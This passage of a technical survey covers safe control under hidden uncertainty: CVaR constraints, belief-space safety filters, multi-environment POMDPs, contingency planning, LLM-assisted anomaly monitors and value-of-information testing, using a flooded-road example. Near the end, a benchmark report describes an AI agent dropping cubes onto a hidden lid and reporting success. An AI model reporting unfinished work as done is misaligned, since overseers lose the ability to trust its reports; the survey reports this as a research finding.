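A fixed unknown can affect every decision in the same way, so it may be wrong to treat the decisions as independent. Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, consider a robot arm that has to put a box into a narrow slot. The slot leaves 8.75 mm of clearance on each side, but the camera's estimate of the slot's position has a standard deviation of 12 mm.

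The controller simulates each candidate movement for several possible slot positions. It seeks a low average cost, with an extra penalty for the worst costs, subject to

CVaR_β(−M) ≤ 0,

where M is the smallest safety margin during the movement, negative if the arm breaks a safety limit. This constraint implies that M is at least zero with probability β or more. The reason is that CVaR is never smaller than the loss at the β-quantile, the level that a share β of outcomes do not exceed. If the CVaR of −M is at most zero, that quantile is too.

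The CVaR constraint is stricter than a limit on the probability of harm. Suppose a movement has a 96% chance of leaving a 1-metre margin and a 4% chance of falling short by d metres. The movement meets a 5% limit on the probability of harm however large d is. With β = 0.95, the average shortfall in the worst 5% of outcomes is (4d − 1)/5 metres, counting a margin as a negative shortfall, so the CVaR constraint allows the movement only if d is at most 0.25 metres.

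Enwerem and colleagues add up the risks of T successive decisions and find that every planned movement is safe with probability at least 1 − T(1 − β). This bound holds no matter how the failures depend on each other, but it soon becomes useless. With β = 0.95, it reaches zero after 20 decisions, which the simulated robot makes in one second.

| Controller | Successful insertions | Runs with outside contact |
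|---|---|---|
| CVaR, β = 0.50 | 55% | 27% |
| CVaR, β = 0.90 | 73% | 0% |
| CVaR, β = 0.95 | 82% | 0% |
| Single estimate of the slot position | 50% | 0% |

More cautious settings succeeded more often here, because a collision could spoil the insertion. But the evidence is weak because each setting had only 11 trials, and zero contacts in 11 trials is compatible with a true contact rate above 20%.

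The tested controller doesn't have the theorem's guarantee either. It uses 16 samples of the slot's position, so at β = 0.95 the "worst 5%" is a single sample, and it penalises violations of the constraint instead of ruling them out. Each step took about 1.2 seconds to compute, 24 times the limit for real-time use.

### Verifying a filter together with its inference

A filter that relies on a belief can fail if the belief is wrong. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) tests the filter and the inference that updates its belief as one system. In the example, a car approaches a person crossing the road. The system has to infer whether the person is walking or riding a Segway, and which of nine places they are heading for.

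Each possibility allows a certain range of movements. The filter ignores any possibility whose probability is below a threshold (0.2 for walking or riding) and prepares for the worst movement that the others allow. On the flooded road, a threshold of 0.02 would let such a filter ignore deep water after one "shallow" reading. The belief would still include the probability of deep water, so a later "deep" reading could raise it above the threshold again.

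The filter uses a value function,

V(z) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over u′ of V(z′) },

where x is the physical state, g(x) is its safety margin, and z combines x with the belief. The car chooses u, the person chooses u′ from the movements still under consideration, and z′ is what follows. V is the smallest margin the car can guarantee from then on. Because z includes the belief, the calculation takes account of what the car will learn. The car can approach someone whose intentions are unclear if it will find them out in time to respond.

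The full state has 18 dimensions, too many for an exact calculation, so a neural network approximates V. In 1,000 simulated encounters with a person trained to cause failures, this filter kept the car safe 94.3% of the time and completed the task 99.8% of the time. A filter that always prepared for every movement kept the car safe 77.7% of the time and completed the task 37.6% of the time. That second filter is more cautious in theory, but it was also a neural approximation and was less safe in these simulations.

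The simulated person learned to move in ways that kept the car assigning nearly equal probabilities to walking and riding. The filter's theoretical guarantee holds only if the movements under consideration include the person's actual movement at every step, and this kind of deception can violate that condition.

Hu's verification method deals with the problem as follows:

1. Train a classifier to predict, from the starting state and belief, whether the inference will stay reliable throughout the encounter.
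2. Draw N starting points that the filter considers safe and the classifier trusts.
3. Simulate each encounter with the filter and the inference running together, and count the failures, k.
4. Find a failure rate ε for which Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, where i runs from 0 to k and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N runs.

The sum is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate were ε. If this sum is at most β, the true rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − β. (This β is unrelated to the one in CVaR.) The table shows results for 10-second encounters with β = 0.00001, alongside those of a method that skips the classifier.

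| | Without the classifier | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 20,000 runs | 438 | 107 |
| Failures in which the inference was also wrong | 338 | 101 |
| Certified safety level | 97.34% | 99.21% |

The method without the classifier can raise its certified level by requiring a larger safety margin at every starting point, which brought the level to 98.7% in one case. But the larger margin makes the filter reject many starting points where the inference would have worked. With the classifier, the filter rejects little more than the roughly 5% of starting points where the inference looks unreliable.

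The higher certified level comes partly from leaving out the hard cases. When the classifier rejects a starting point, the car has to return control to the driver or use a more conservative filter, and the 99.21% doesn't cover those cases. The guarantee is also an average over the sampled starting points, against one fixed opponent. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause no more failures than this opponent, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

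The figure is also a limit per encounter. A failure rate of 0.79% would give a 55% chance of at least one failure in 100 independent encounters.

### One policy for several possible models

Sometimes nobody can defend a prior at all. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, give the example of experts who disagree about how to model the conservation of an endangered bird. Averaging their models would require a weight for each expert. A *multi-environment POMDP* instead keeps the models separate and looks for the policy with the best worst-case result:

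max over π of minᵢ Vᵢ(π),

where Vᵢ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment i. A *hidden-model POMDP* is essentially the same thing under another name. The true environment stays fixed during the run, so the policy can learn about it from observations. Many older robust methods let the environment change at every step, as if the floodgate could be open for one reading and shut for the next, which can make them needlessly cautious.

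The best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose we have no probabilities for the two possible conditions of the car 30 metres from the water, and we treat each condition as a separate environment.

| Policy | Loss if deep, clear road | Loss if shallow, close follower | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Brake hard | 5 | 60 | 60 |
| Drive on with probability 0.355, otherwise brake hard | 38.7 | 38.7 | 38.7 |

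The 38.7 is an average over the random choice. A car that drives into deep water still loses 100, and an operator may find it hard to justify a crash that followed from a random number. If the designers insist on a fixed response, the lowest worst-case loss is 60.

The worst-case rule's choice depends on which models are on the list, although the rule needs no prior over them. In the floodgate example, continuing after a "shallow" reading and stopping after "deep" has an expected loss of 2.4 with the gate open and 1.3 with it shut, not counting the reading itself. If someone adds a model in which 90% of floods are deep, the same policy has an expected loss of 13 under that model, and the rule then selects stopping at every flood. The losses must also be comparable across models. Bovy and colleagues warn that an expert who uses larger numbers than the others could bias the policy towards their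 own model.

### Computing the policy

Bovy and colleagues use the fact that the best worst case equals the best average result under the least favourable prior. For the car near the water, that prior gives deep water a probability of 0.39, the point at which driving on and braking hard are equally good. Their algorithm works like this:

1. Start with a few simple policies and record the value of each from every starting state.
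2. Find the prior under which the best of these policies does worst.
3. Use an ordinary POMDP solver to look for better policies under that prior.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the upper and lower bounds on the result are close enough, then calculate how often to use each policy.

They tested the algorithm on a task in which a robot collects rocks without knowing which ones are valuable. On a three-by-three grid with one valuable rock and two possible environments, the algorithm took about twice as long as solving the environments separately. It took 18 times as long with three environments and 65 times as long with four. The resulting policy earned nearly as much as the best policy for each known environment, and far more than a policy designed for the wrong one.

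*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for problems with a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. The algorithm maintains a separate belief for each environment and rules out an environment after an observation that is impossible in it. It builds policies backwards from the last step and computes each policy's expected reward in every environment. It discards a policy if another does at least as well in every environment. In the example above, it would keep both driving on and braking hard, because each is better in one environment.

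On a robot-navigation task with a horizon of two, this took 0.02 seconds, compared with 304 seconds for the 2025 algorithm. On one of the rock-collecting tasks, it took 19 seconds and the 2025 algorithm took 43.

Neither algorithm can handle thousands of environments. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) limits the policy to a small number of memory states and improves it gradually. A verification tool finds the environment in which the current policy does worst, the algorithm adjusts the policy to do better there, and the process repeats. The tool groups together environments in which an action has the same effect, so it doesn't have to check them one at a time.

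In a small example, a robot has to get past an obstacle that could be in any of three places. A policy designed for one place hits the obstacle at least once on average when the obstacle is in one of the others. The robust policy uses two memory states to locate the obstacle, and has at most about a 2% chance of hitting it in any of the three places.

| Method | Large solved example | Computing time | Guarantee |
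|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the least favourable prior | 99 states, 2 environments | 21 minutes | within a chosen error |
| Backward construction | 574 states, 35 environments, 5 steps | 13 minutes | exact |
| Gradual improvement | 737 states, about 131,000 environments | 1 hour (time limit) | none that the policy is the best |

Galesloot and colleagues compared their method with policies designed for one environment or for the average over several. On the three largest problems, the best of these policies reached only 64% to 81% of the new method's worst-case score. Part of that gap arose because the other methods could handle only ten sampled environments, while the new method used every environment. When all the methods used the same ten, the new one still had the best worst-case score on four of six problems.

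On a problem with 1,600 environments, the new method scored 23% better when it trained on ten of them than when it trained on all of them with the same one-hour limit. The method can settle on a good policy that is not the best, so it provides a usable policy with a verified worst case but does not prove that the policy is optimal.

Brice and colleagues also proved that finding the best worst case over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, as it is for a single POMDP. PSPACE-complete problems can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, but every known algorithm for them can take exponential time. The proof uses the fact that a random choice among at most n fixed policies is enough for n environments. Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can solve every case exactly, even with one environment.

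Simpler models might be easier to solve. According to *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026), earlier finite-horizon results for several environments covered only fully observable models and the general case, leaving most of the restricted models in between unclassified. In the general case, the main practical obstacle is the length of the horizon, which affected Brice and colleagues' computing times more than the number of states or environments did. The longest horizon they solved was seven steps.

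## Keep more than one response available

The car that has no safe response 30 metres from the water got there by driving on at 60 metres, when gentle braking was still safe under both conditions. Slowing down then would have kept both stopping and continuing possible, and the car could have chosen between them later with more information. A *contingency plan* works this way, with one shared first part and several continuations. Later observations determine which continuation the system follows.

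Pryor and Collins's *Planning for Contingencies* (1996) gives the example of a driver who plans to take one avenue, and another if the first is blocked. They argued that a planner that ignores possible problems can lose options. Someone who trusts a sunny forecast and leaves the umbrella at home can't use it when it rains. Their program, Cassandra, produced plans with separate steps for gathering information and for deciding what to do with it. On the flooded road, looking for the kerb at 20 metres would be an information step, and choosing to stop or continue a decision step.

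### The rule for the shared part

The first actions must be the same under all conditions that still look alike, because the car cannot act on a difference it hasn't observed. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, write this as a constraint on the plan:

u_k(b) = u_k(b′) for every step k < τ(b, b′).

Here b and b′ are two possible futures, such as one with shallow water and one with deep. u_k(b) is the plan's action at step k in future b, and τ(b, b′) is the first step at which the car's information distinguishes the two futures.

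The plan must also keep the car safe throughout each possible future and end in a state from which a simple controller can keep it safe from then on. The shared part must therefore be safe under every condition still possible, while each continuation only has to be safe under its own condition. Among plans that meet these requirements, the planner picks the one that performs best on average, often weighting each future by its probability. The weights don't relax the safety requirement, so the plan must allow for deep water even when it is unlikely. The car carries out only the first action, then takes new readings and plans again.

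*Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles* (Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes, 2019) tests a contingency controller on a Volkswagen in a snow-covered left turn that might be icy. At every step, the controller planned one path for the grip of snow and another for the much lower grip of ice, both starting with the same steering command. As a result, the car went wide and steered early, which made the turn gentler. When the turn was polished ice, an ordinary controller that planned only for snow slid off the road, while the contingency controller drifted 20 cm over the edge. On snow, the contingency controller deviated only slightly from the middle of the lane.

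These were demonstrations, not a trial with many runs. The controller could only steer, and Alsterda and colleagues concede that slowing down might have been the simplest solution.

### Why averaging separate plans can fail

Making the best plan for each condition separately and then combining the plans, for example by averaging their actions, can fail. Suppose the car is 49 metres from the water at 40 mph. The plan for shallow water is to keep going, and the plan for deep water is to brake at 4 m/s². With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is to brake at 0.4 m/s². After a reaction time of half a second, the car would brake too gently to stop and would enter the water at 38 mph, so the plan fails if the water is deep.

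Averaging the expected losses can also fail, though less obviously. Suppose the car is at 60 metres, with a 0.2 probability that the water is deep and the road behind is clear, and a 0.8 probability that the water is shallow and another vehicle is close behind. The best plan for the deep-water case alone is to drive on and brake hard later, with a loss of 5. For the shallow-water case alone, it is to drive on throughout, with no loss. Both plans start with driving on, and their average loss, weighted by probability, is only 1.

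| Choice at 60 metres | Average loss from the separate plans | True average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 1 | 20 |
| Brake gently to a stop | 5 | 5 |

The figure of 1 wrongly assumes that the readings at 30 metres will show which condition the car faces. Without that information, the car's best option there is to drive on, with an average loss of 20. The constraint on the shared part prevents this mistake by requiring the two plans to be identical for as long as the readings are the same in both conditions.

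Planners that solve each hidden state separately and combine the values also undervalue information, because they are built on the assumption that it will arrive anyway. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) proves that these planners are suboptimal whenever an action yields information worth more than the reward given up to get it.

### The latest moment to decide

A contingency plan is useful only if the car learns what it needs before one of its options closes. For stopping, the latest decision point is

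d = vt + v²/2a,

where v is the speed, t is the reaction time and a is the braking. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², the distances are:

| | 40 mph | 20 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Travelled before braking starts | 9 m | 4 m |
| Travelled while braking | 40 m | 10 m |
| Latest decision point | 49 m | 14 m |

Slowing to 20 mph therefore gives the car another 34 metres to gather more information. In the kerb model, the reading at 20 metres comes in time at any speed up to about 24 mph.

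The car has to slow down before it reaches the 49-metre point. If it detects the water at 100 metres, it has 2.9 seconds to decide if it keeps its speed, or about 8 seconds if it starts braking to 20 mph immediately. The extra time helps only if the later readings are better than the early ones, or at least don't repeat their errors. The calculation should also use the lowest grip still possible. With braking of 3 m/s², the latest decision points move back to 62 and 18 metres.

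Slowing down creates some risk from traffic behind. If the driver behind copies the car's braking 1.5 seconds late, the gap shrinks by 1.5 times the change in speed. That is 13 metres when the car slows from 40 to 20 mph, and 27 metres when it stops. A driver following 20 metres back therefore has enough room if the car slows to 20 mph, but not if it stops. Slowing first also gives that driver a chance to drop back before the car has to stop.

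In traffic, the planner has to estimate when it will have enough evidence to predict another vehicle's path and how long it can wait before choosing its own. *Motion Planning under Uncertainty* (2024) estimates how long it will take before the other vehicle's position clearly fits only one predicted path. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) compares a similar estimate with the longest the car can postpone its decision. If the evidence would come too late, the planner looks for a backup corridor. If that doesn't solve the problem, it makes the plan branch at the last possible moment. The plan is then formally feasible, but the car may still have to choose before the evidence arrives.

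A plan performs worse if it expects the answer too early or too late. *RACP* (2024) compared branching times, the points at which the plan assumes it will know the other driver's intention, in simulated overtaking and at a T-junction. The car drove less cautiously and took more risk when the plan assumed an early answer. Assuming a late answer made the car more cautious than a planner that knew the intention from the start. A branching time in the middle of the planning period came closest to that planner.

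Different facts can also become clear at different times. A rear sensor might show the road behind within a second, while the kerb becomes visible only at 20 metres. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) therefore lets a plan branch several times, whereas the earlier method assumed that all the uncertainty disappears at once.

### Holding recoveries open while a slow model decides

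Sometimes the system already has the evidence but needs time to interpret it. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system designed for this case. In the paper's example, a delivery drone might find its landing site on fire or find something unfamiliar but harmless there. A language model could distinguish the two, but not within one control step.

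AESOP split the monitor into a fast part and a slow part. The fast part turned a description of the scene into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and compared it with embeddings from past normal operation. It raised an alarm if the scene was less familiar than about 95% of the normal ones. The slow part, a language model, then chose whether to carry on or attempt one of several recoveries, such as landing in a field.

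The planner kept the recoveries reachable in the meantime:

1. During normal flight, it calculated a normal path and a path to each available recovery area. All of them had to begin with the same command.
2. The recovery paths also had to stay identical for K steps, where K was the longest the language model could take to answer.
3. After an alarm, the drone followed this shared part, which usually meant slowing down.
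4. When the answer came, the drone either resumed its task or took the path to the chosen recovery.

Sinha and colleagues proved that the drone reaches the chosen recovery area within a fixed time if the language model answers within K steps and the model of the drone's motion is right. In a simulation with 500 scenarios, they allowed 1.5 seconds for the answer, and the drone reached the chosen area every time. It succeeded in 23% of scenarios with the group's 2023 planner, which ignored the delay, and in 15% when it started planning a recovery only after the danger was known.

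In the hardware tests, however, the language models took longer than 1.5 seconds. The table applies their average times to the flooded road. It shows how far from the water the car must be when the alarm comes so that it can keep its speed while waiting for the model and still stop in time.

| Time to answer | Alarm needed at 40 mph | Alarm needed at 20 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s (assumed in the simulation) | 76 m | 28 m |
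| 3.1 s (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 104 m | 42 m |
| 18.9 s (GPT-4) | 387 m | 183 m |

Newer models have replaced these two, but a planner still needs an upper limit on the delay rather than an average. Over a mobile network, that limit could be much higher than the usual delay.

The proof also doesn't cover how well the language model judges a scene. In a text-based test with an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a recovery in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. The fast detector can miss anomalies too, and the language model never examines a scene that the detector passes. On simulated driving scenes, the best text-based version of the detector flagged 95% of the anomalies and a smaller one flagged 69%.

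### Preparing fallback locations in advance

AESOP's designers chose its recovery areas, so they had to know in advance where the drone could land. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that has the robot find fallback locations itself and moves the slow reasoning to before the alarm. During normal operation, a vision-language model marks places in the camera image that fit a general description, such as "empty flat roofs", and the robot stores their positions. Another model lists types of danger to expect, such as "near human" or "high temperature".

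FORTRESS then sets a threshold for each danger, using descriptions of scenes known to be safe. A place counts as unsafe if its description is closer to the danger than almost all the safe descriptions are. The system can therefore accept a ladder but avoid a person standing on one.

| Step on the drone hardware | Average time | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Find fallback locations | 5.8 s | before the alarm |
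| List possible dangers | 3.7 to 15.7 s, depending on the model | before the alarm |
| Set the thresholds | 3.9 to 5.4 s, depending on the model | before the alarm |
| Check the safety of a place | 0.011 s | after the alarm |
| Plan a path | 1.3 s | after the alarm |

In a simulated city, FORTRESS produced safe plans for landing on a roof more than 90% of the time. Ganai and colleagues compared it with a version of AESOP that found roofs the same way. That version sometimes planned routes close to fire trucks or people because its planner avoided physical obstacles but did not account for other dangers. Another method kept its distance from every object and often found no route.

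Stored locations can go out of date, so FORTRESS checks them again when it plans a path. It can still miss dangers; its best version recognised 82% of the unsafe scenes in data from a walking robot in a construction area. FORTRESS also assumes that fallback locations don't move, so it can't use a gap in moving traffic as one.

FORTRESS prepares destinations but, unlike AESOP, doesn't restrict the robot's normal path to keep them reachable. A fast vehicle could store a perfectly good stopping place and then pass the last point from which it could get there. At 40 mph, a car travels 23 metres in the 1.3 seconds that planning takes. The two designs could complement each other, with one finding the locations and the other keeping at least one of them within reach. (Which fallback to choose is a separate question, treated in a later section.)

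### Obstacles that may be hidden from view

A hidden condition can move, as when a truck hides another vehicle. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three Waymo collisions with road users who had been hidden by other vehicles. In October 2023, a Waymo car in San Francisco hit a car that had been behind a bus. In February 2024, a Waymo car in the same city hit a cyclist who had been behind a delivery truck. That April in Phoenix, a Waymo car collided with a vehicle that was turning left across its path, hidden by an SUV in the next lane. The injuries were minor, and the reports don't assign blame.

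Their planner tracks every position and speed that a hidden vehicle could have. When an empty stretch of road comes into view, the planner rules out the possibilities that would have put a vehicle there. It then plans for two outcomes. In the "hope" branch, nothing comes out from behind the truck. In the "prepare" branch, something does, and the car must still be able to avoid it.

The planner takes into account that the car will see more as it moves, so it can drive less cautiously than a planner that assumes the hidden area will stay unknown. The safety guarantee assumes that the car perceives everything in its line of sight perfectly and hidden vehicles obey the traffic rules. Nyberg and colleagues demonstrate the planner in one simulated scenario.

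A safety filter can do a similar job without replacing the planner. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *OcclusionCBF*, extend the barrier functions described earlier by requiring a backup manoeuvre to remain available at all times. The filter works as follows:

1. Take each region that the robot cannot see, and expand it by v̄s + r. Here v̄ is the highest speed of a hidden obstacle, s is the number of seconds ahead, and r allows for the size of the robot and the obstacle.
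2. Simulate the backup manoeuvre. It must stay outside the expanding regions, and end in a state from which the robot can remain safe.
3. Choose the command closest to the controller's that keeps such a manoeuvre available.

Suppose a truck hides a side road. If the nearest hidden point is 12 metres from the car's lane and nothing there moves faster than 8 m/s, nothing hidden can reach the lane for at least 1.5 seconds, ignoring the size of the vehicles. A backup manoeuvre is safe if it gets the car past the junction within that time or stops it short of the junction.

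Kim and colleagues prove that the filter always allows at least one command, the first command of the backup manoeuvre. The robot then avoids every hidden obstacle that stays within the assumed speed. The proof makes the demanding assumption that the robot still has a valid backup after each new observation. A new hidden region can appear when one moving obstacle passes behind another, and the method does not guarantee that the old backup will still work.

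In simulations with many moving obstacles, the filter had the highest success rate of the methods that kept all their safety constraints strict. With the most obstacles, it succeeded in 86 of 100 runs for a robot with limited turning and in 70 of 100 for one with limited acceleration. In the other runs, the robot did not finish the route safely, for instance because it crashed or the filter found no allowed command. The software checked the backup manoeuvre only at separate moments, while the proof assumes a continuous check.

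Each update took 1.6 to 4.5 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 187 for the four planners in the comparison. In a test with small wheeled robots and a wall that blocked the view, a robot using an ordinary filter reacted only when the other robot appeared, and they collided. With the new filter, the robot steered away from the hidden area beforehand and reached the goal.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

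All these methods rely on an explicit model of how the robot and the obstacles move. A *world model* is a neural network that learns from recorded experience to predict the outcome of an action. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) showed why planning with a world model can fail when some mistakes are permanent.

In the paper's example, the direct route to a goal crosses thin ice and takes 10 steps if the ice holds. Half the time the agent falls through and stays stuck until the episode ends at step 50. The direct route therefore takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average, while a detour always takes 20. A standard world model predicts the average of the two outcomes, which is neither a crossing nor a fall. Because this prediction doesn't show the danger, the planner chooses the direct route.

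Their planner, CoLaP, leaves the world model as it is and makes three changes:

- It samples eight possible futures for each plan.
- It scores each future by the estimated time to reach the goal, not by how close the agent ends up. An agent that has fallen through the ice near the goal scores badly, because it can never get there.
- It lets the plan branch after an observation. Futures that would look alike at that point have to share a continuation, which is the same constraint as before.

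Branching matters in another example, where one of two doors is locked. Either door is 10 steps away, and a wrong guess adds 8 more, so guessing takes 14 steps on average. Checking a switch that shows which door is unlocked adds 2 steps, for a total of 12. A planner limited to one fixed sequence of actions can't use what the switch shows, so it scores the detour as wasted steps.

The table gives success rates for some of the nine simulated tasks.

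| Task | Existing planner for the same world model | Several futures, one fixed plan | CoLaP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin ice | 75.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Locked door | 0% | 59.0% | 71.0% |
| Robot arm near a damaging patch | 57.0% | 66.5% | 90.5% |
| Pushing a block around a pit | 37.5% | 15.0% | 13.5% |
| Average of all nine tasks | 45.4% | 60.0% | 66.8% |

Most of the improvement came from sampling futures and scoring them by time. On four tasks where the accident came without warning, removing branching lowered success by only 1 to 4 percentage points. Branching helped more on the locked-door task, where the agent could learn something useful in time. When a perfect simulator replaced the learned model, branching raised success on that task from 59% to 87%. On the task with the pit, the planner looked only five steps ahead and rarely completed the safe route, so Chowdhury and colleagues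 conclude that better scoring cannot help a planner that would fail even without the hazard.

CoLaP minimises an average, so it doesn't rule out irreversible accidents. In the ice example, the penalty for a fall is only the 40 steps left in the episode. If the chance of falling were below one in four, the direct route across the ice would have the lower average time, so the planner would take it. For a car, the designers would have to assign a much larger loss to a drowning or add a separate limit on its probability.

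### When hedging fails

Hedging fails if the responses stop being possible before the monitor can tell which condition it faces. Zheng and colleagues define each condition's *inevitable failure set* as the states from which no control can prevent failure. A car at 40 mph that waits for the kerb reading enters the set for deep water well before it can see the kerb.

The evidence may also arrive without settling the question. With the noisy depth sensor, the two futures never become completely distinguishable, so a strict plan would have to prescribe the same actions in both forever. In practice, a planner can treat a condition as settled once its probability passes a threshold, which Zheng and colleagues illustrate with 0.95. One "shallow" reading passes that threshold but leaves a 1.4% chance of deep water, so the plan accepts a limited risk and no longer guarantees safety.

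The shared first part can itself be unsafe under one of the conditions. Suppose another car may be only 10 metres behind, with a driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds. Slowing to 20 mph would close the gap by 13 metres and cause a collision. The car can slow only to about 25 mph without being hit. At that speed it has to decide 21 metres before the water, which is one metre before the kerb becomes visible.

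## Gather more evidence: test the environment or ask a person

Slowing down gives the car more time, but that helps only if the car gets useful information before it has to decide. It could take another sensor reading, test the road or the water directly, or ask a person who can see its camera images. Each of these uses time or other resources and can give a wrong answer, and some take longer than the car can wait.

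### What a reading is worth

The *value of information* is the amount by which a piece of evidence lowers the expected loss, before subtracting the cost of getting it:

value = minₐ E[L(x, a)] − Eₒ[ minₐ E[L(x, a) | o] ],

where L(x, a) is the loss, as before, and o is the result of the reading. The first term is the best the car can do without the reading. The second lets it choose a different action after each result.

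Without a reading, the best choice on the flooded road is to stop, which has a loss of 5. The table shows the calculation with a reading.

| Result | Probability | Best action | Expected loss after this result | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Shallow" | 0.73 | continue | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| "Deep" | 0.27 | stop | 5 | 1.35 |
| Total | 1 | | | 2.35 |

The reading is therefore worth 5 − 2.35 = 2.65. Taking it adds a loss of 1, so the expected loss falls from 5 to 3.35. A perfect sensor would cut the loss to 0.5, because the car would stop only at the one flood in ten that is deep, so no evidence about the depth can be worth more than 4.5.

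A reading is useful only if it could change what the car does. If deep water is very unlikely, the car continues even after a "deep" reading, and if deep water is very likely, it stops even after a "shallow" one. Using this sensor carries a penalty of 1, so it is worthwhile only when the probability of deep water is between about 0.023 and 0.22.

The value of a second reading also depends on the decision rule. After one "shallow" reading, a car that minimises expected loss would continue. A second reading would reduce its expected loss by only 0.19, which is less than the loss that taking the reading adds. A car with a harm limit of 0.005 would have to stop after one "shallow" reading. A second independent "shallow" reading would lower the probability of deep water from 0.014 to 0.0017 and allow it to continue, so the second reading is worth 3.8 to that car.

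### Deciding when to stop testing

In *sequential testing*, the policy decides after each result whether to act or take another reading. The standard method, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, sets two thresholds and continues testing while the evidence lies between them. For two simple hypotheses and independent readings, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average.

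The table compares some rules for the flooded road. All but the second keep within the harm limit of 0.005 when the car decides. The losses include those from taking the readings.

| Rule | Average number of readings | Share of shallow floods crossed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 0 | 0% | 5.00 |
| Take one reading, continue after "shallow" | 1 | 80% | 3.35 |
| Always take two, continue if both are "shallow" | 2 | 64% | 4.22 |
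| Take the second only if the first is "shallow" | 1.73 | 64% | 3.95 |
| Same, but after "shallow" then "deep", take up to two more and continue if both are "shallow" | 2.00 | 74% | 3.76 |

The last rule uses as many readings on average as the third but leads to more crossings of shallow floods, because it takes readings where they can still change the decision.

A monitor that values readings one at a time can end a test too early. Suppose the car minimises expected loss and the first reading is "deep". One "shallow" reading would lower the probability of deep water only to 0.059, so the car would still stop, which makes a single further reading worthless. Two "shallow" readings would lower it to 0.008, and the car would no longer stop. If the car takes a second reading, and a third only when the second is "shallow", its expected loss from that point is 4.75, slightly better than the 5 for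 stopping at once.

The car also has limited road in which to take readings. At one reading per second, it can take only two in the 2.9 seconds it has if it keeps driving at 40 mph. Braking immediately to 20 mph gives it about 8 seconds, which is enough for the last rule in the table.

### Readings that repeat the same error

The rules in the table assume that the sensor's errors are independent, but a reflection that causes one false "shallow" reading may also cause the next. Suppose the second reading copies the first with probability r and is otherwise independent.

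| Probability that the second reading is a copy | Probability of deep water after two "shallow" readings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0017 |
| 0.1 | 0.0032 |
| 0.25 | 0.0053 |
| 0.5 | 0.0084 |
| 1 | 0.014 |

If more than about 23% of second readings copy the first, two "shallow" readings are not enough to meet the harm limit. A monitor that assumes the readings are independent would still calculate 0.0017 in every row, so designers have to take several readings of the same flood to measure how often errors repeat. A different kind of evidence, such as a view from another angle or the behaviour of the car in front, is often more useful than another reading from the same sensor.

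### When the test is dangerous

Some tests can cause the harm they are meant to prevent. Suppose the car can creep forward until its front wheels are in the water. This always reveals the depth and adds 1 to the loss, but if the water is deep, the car floods with probability q, which adds another 100. The expected loss is then 1.5 + 9.5q, which is higher than the noisy sensor's once q passes about 0.19.

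The harm limit is stricter. Before any reading, creeping forward causes harm with probability 0.1q, so a limit of 0.005 allows it only if q is at most 0.05. After one "shallow" reading, the same limit allows creeping forward for any q up to 0.365. The car should therefore take the harmless reading first.

### A robot and an invisible lid

Even a safe test helps only if it can distinguish the conditions that matter, and somebody has to think of those conditions. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with AI agents that controlled a simulated robot arm. It used 40 tasks, each with three versions and a hidden trap, such as a key that turns only one way or a bar with a weight concealed at one end. The researchers checked that a scripted controller could complete every version if it knew about the trap, and that one without this knowledge failed.

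The agents received two camera images and the arm's position after each movement. They had up to three attempts and learned only after each one ended whether it had succeeded.

| Model | Success on the first attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 47.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.7% | 54.2% |
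| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7.5% | 20.0% |

The two best agents did worst on tasks with deceptive shapes, succeeding on 20% of first attempts. They succeeded on 22% to 28% of long tasks that combined several traps, and on 33% of tasks with hidden physical properties. On the tasks that reset after a failure, GPT-6 Astra succeeded within three attempts 86% of the time when it had a record of its earlier attempts, and 62% of the time when it didn't.

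In one task, the agent had to put two red cubes in a red box and two blue cubes in a blue box. A nearly invisible lid covered the blue box. Opus 5.5 released the blue cubes on top of the lid and reported success.

A fresh agent then received the record of that attempt and was told that the attempt had failed. It tried to lower a blue cube to a height of 4.5 cm, but the arm stopped at 6.1 cm. The agent concluded that the cube had touched the front wall of the box. It moved the cube further in and tried again, but the arm stopped at the same height. The agent then decided that the cube was on the floor of the box and let go.

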